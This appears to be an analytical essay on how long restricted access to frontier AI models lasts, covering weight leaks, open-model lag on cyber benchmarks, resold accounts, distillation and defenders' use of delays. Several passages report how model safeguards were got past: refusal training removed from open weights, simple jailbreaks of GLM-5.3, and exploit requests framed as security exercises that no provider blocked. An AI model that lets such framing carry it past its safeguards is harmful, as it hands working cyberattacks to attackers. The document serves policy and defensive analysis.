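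David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI until March and still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had pushed for the order to be voluntary. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports his argument that mandatory licensing would amount to regulatory capture, with the largest companies shaping the rules in their own favor. Other opponents of licensing worry more about American leadership. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that holding back the technology would only leave the United States behind. The recall did not lead Sacks to abandon the voluntary approach. He wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" and that the problem should be easy to resolve.

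Critics of the secret framework think it could cause the capture that Sacks wanted to avoid. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 25 other groups from left and right asked the president to publish it, arguing that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. These developers were largely left out of the August briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). But Forlini's sources saw a variety of smaller companies at one meeting, so the exclusion was probably not complete.

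Anthropic lost its best product for 19 days that summer and OpenAI had to postpone a launch, so the large companies did not obviously benefit. But they were better able to deal with the government. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days and met officials, in person or online, almost daily. A company of 30 people could not have done that or known which official to call. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would help such a company more than another voluntary commitment would. Conner wants Congress to go further and give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

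## How long restricted access lasts: copies, leaks and resale

A developer that restricts a model gives approved users a lead over everyone else. The lead lasts until anyone can get the same ability without the developer's permission. This can happen when someone leaks the weights or a rival publishes a model that is about as good.

When restricted access ends depends on what counts as the same ability. Leaked weights are the same model, so nobody needs to compare them. With a rival's model, somebody has to choose a test, and an easy test gives an earlier date because weaker models can pass it. For example, the demonstration that led to the recall of Fable 5 would be an easy test, since even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write it.

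| Restricted model | Restriction began | Unrestricted equivalent | Interval | How people judged similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | Copy by Brown University students, August 2019 | About six months | Skill at predicting text |
| Stable Diffusion | Hosted release, 2022 | Leaked weights | 12 days | Same weights |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | Leaked weights, 3 March 2023 | 7 days | Same weights |
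| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3's weights, late August 2026 (disputed) | Four to five months, or longer | Ability to build working cyberattacks |

### GPT-2, Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the full-size GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the published code of Grover, the Allen Institute's model. OpenAI had kept its training text private, so they collected their own from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it.

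They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The copy scored about the same as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Perplexity is a fair test of general language ability, but it doesn't measure how well a model writes believable fake news, which was OpenAI's main worry.

The interval could have ended sooner. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason against it. Solaiman and colleagues record that he decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. If his model was as good as intended, his decision extended the interval by about seven weeks. The Brown students published their copy, partly to show how easy copying was. OpenAI concluded that withholding GPT-2 could no longer work because motivated people could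 reproduce it.

The students also published their collection of training text, which others could use to build their own models. In 2023 it still had close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Leaks are much faster than copying because nobody has to train a new model. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. The company already planned to publish them, so the leak mostly took away its control over the timing.

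Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied. A week after Meta announced the model, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Every approved researcher had received a complete copy, so the restriction depended on all of them keeping their copies private.

### Mythos Preview and its rivals

An unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic never distributed the model's weights. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders*, an AI-written article, attributes this to TechCrunch, which is thin evidence for a serious breach. People who gain unauthorised access to a hosted model lose it when the developer closes the account they are using, so the breach did much less to end the restriction than a leak of the weights would have.

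A breach becomes more likely as a programme adds partners. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach is about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its expansion in June.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed rival, came close to matching Mythos Preview in the same month. In AISI's tests, as reported by Machine Herald citing The Decoder, GPT-5.5 completed a full attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single expert-level tasks.

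Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), at Epoch AI, made a broader comparison by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. They placed Mythos Preview well past GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the trend. In any case, the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release did not make the ability available without restriction.

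Open-weight models took longer. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. But CAISI judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Both findings can be true, because an attacker who has found a bug still has to build a working exploit. In July, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building. CAISI ranked it above GLM-5.2.

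Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Zhipu's own figures, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both on ExploitBench.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote on 29 September that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They judged this by whether a model could build a complete exploit on its own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, and outside results are more mixed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries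 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Epoch AI's estimate implies a longer interval. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry matches GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The interval ended after four to five months by Anthropic's standard, but it was still running in October by Epoch AI's.

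### How far open models trail

A simple formula, which the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses, defines the lag:

lag = *D* − *T*

An open model's lag is the time between *D*, the date it came out, and *T*, the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level.

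Barry's figure of six to seven months, published on 16 October, is the newest for hacking. It uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figure depends on a single open model, so it could change with the next release.

AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months came from two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the first, a set of 70 narrow tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on these tasks. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on it as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such network tests. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly,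 because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by AISI's method. Barry's larger figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. A separate Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, put the lag in offensive hacking at 5.7 months.

Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability vary more. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's general index. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so I trust the private results more. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored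 above GPT-6 Astra, which was less than two months old, on one general index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

These comparisons leave out the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic hold internally, so open models are further behind the true frontier than the measured gap.

The lag gives a rough idea of what a delay can achieve. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted about two weeks, Anthropic's next training run is delayed by at least six weeks, and OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2.

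| Delay | Share of a 4-month lag | Share of a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 12% | 7% |
| Six weeks | 35% | 21% |
| Nine months | 225% | 138% |

Two weeks is long enough to find and fix some faults in the product itself, but few outside organisations can repair their systems that quickly. Six weeks would let a browser maker ship several updates. During the last two and a half to five months of a nine-month restriction, people could now download a model about as good as the restricted one.

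An unusually large advance could make the lag longer. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, closed models on the old trend would have reached its level in about November 2026, and open models four to seven months later. AISI warns that its lag figures do not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

The table assumes that rivals improve at the same pace whether or not they can use the restricted model. Some may learn from its answers, in which case restricting access also slows their progress.

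### Resold accounts and distillation

People can also get round a restriction by buying resold access instead of waiting for an open model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

A reseller opens accounts, or takes over other people's, and passes customers' requests through them. The developer can see who holds the account but may never learn who sent the requests. If the developer bans the account, the reseller can move customers to another, though identity checks slow this down.

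The developer's safety classifiers still check requests from a resold public account. A trusted-access account is more valuable to an attacker because it faces fewer of these checks. OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity had thousands of verified defenders by May, so the company should plan on some of them sharing or losing control of their accounts. It can look for signs such as log-ins from distant places or far more traffic than one person could produce, but a large security firm's normal use may show similar signs.

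In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The new model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA had and cost less than $600 to make.

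On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as standard practice. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the American government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

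The disagreement affects how long a restriction can be expected to last. If rivals catch up mainly through distillation, keeping a model from the public could delay them by months, but if distillation plays only a minor role, the restriction will barely slow them. The Brown students didn't need GPT-2's outputs because they could work from OpenAI's paper and Grover's code. Resale also makes distillation harder to stop, since a company that loses its own accounts can buy access through someone else's.

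### What people did with the time

Uren (2026) argued in a Lawfare newsletter in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. On this view, restriction mainly inconveniences honest users, because attackers will soon have the same abilities. Open models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

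AISI draws a different conclusion from the same trend. It calls the lag preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have anything similar. Either view can be right about a given release, depending on whether defenders use the time.

OpenAI and its partners used the GPT-2 delay fairly well. They studied how believable the model's articles were, and three months before the Brown copy appeared, OpenAI published sample text for people building detectors. The danger turned out to be modest, so the research was probably more useful than the delay.

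Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaked too soon for institutions to do much review. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Meta was also restricting who could have LLaMA rather than preparing for a date when everyone would have it, so nobody was using the week before the leak to get ready for wider access.

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. Zhipu trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor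 its work.

Most of this protection was weak once the weights were public. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the screening and monitoring, and refusal training is often easy to reverse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Zhipu reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects with the model, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Helping maintainers fix them would have been a better use of a delay, but would have taken far more than two weeks.

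Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before the planned release of the model's weights on 4 November, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the ability is really gone, an attacker would have to train it back in, which should take more work than removing the model's refusals.

Defenders have made the most use of the period of restricted access to Mythos. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, although open-source maintainers have been slow to patch theirs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview appeared. But Chauvin and colleagues caution that spending on finding vulnerabilities rose sharply at the same time, so a weaker model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Even if so, the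 restriction gave companies a reason to spend the money before attackers had a similar model.

A security fix protects users only if it reaches them in time. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them, so an attacker can study a fix and work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, using only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model broke into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

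Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The full project cost over $100,000 because the researchers first had to build a realistic test environment. They framed the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though a better model or better prompts might have succeeded.

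Mozilla, one of Project Glasswing's successes, has since patched a previously unknown flaw the researchers reported, which should make similar attacks harder. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but an attacker who needs 12 hours still has most of the week left. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would give attackers less time to study them.
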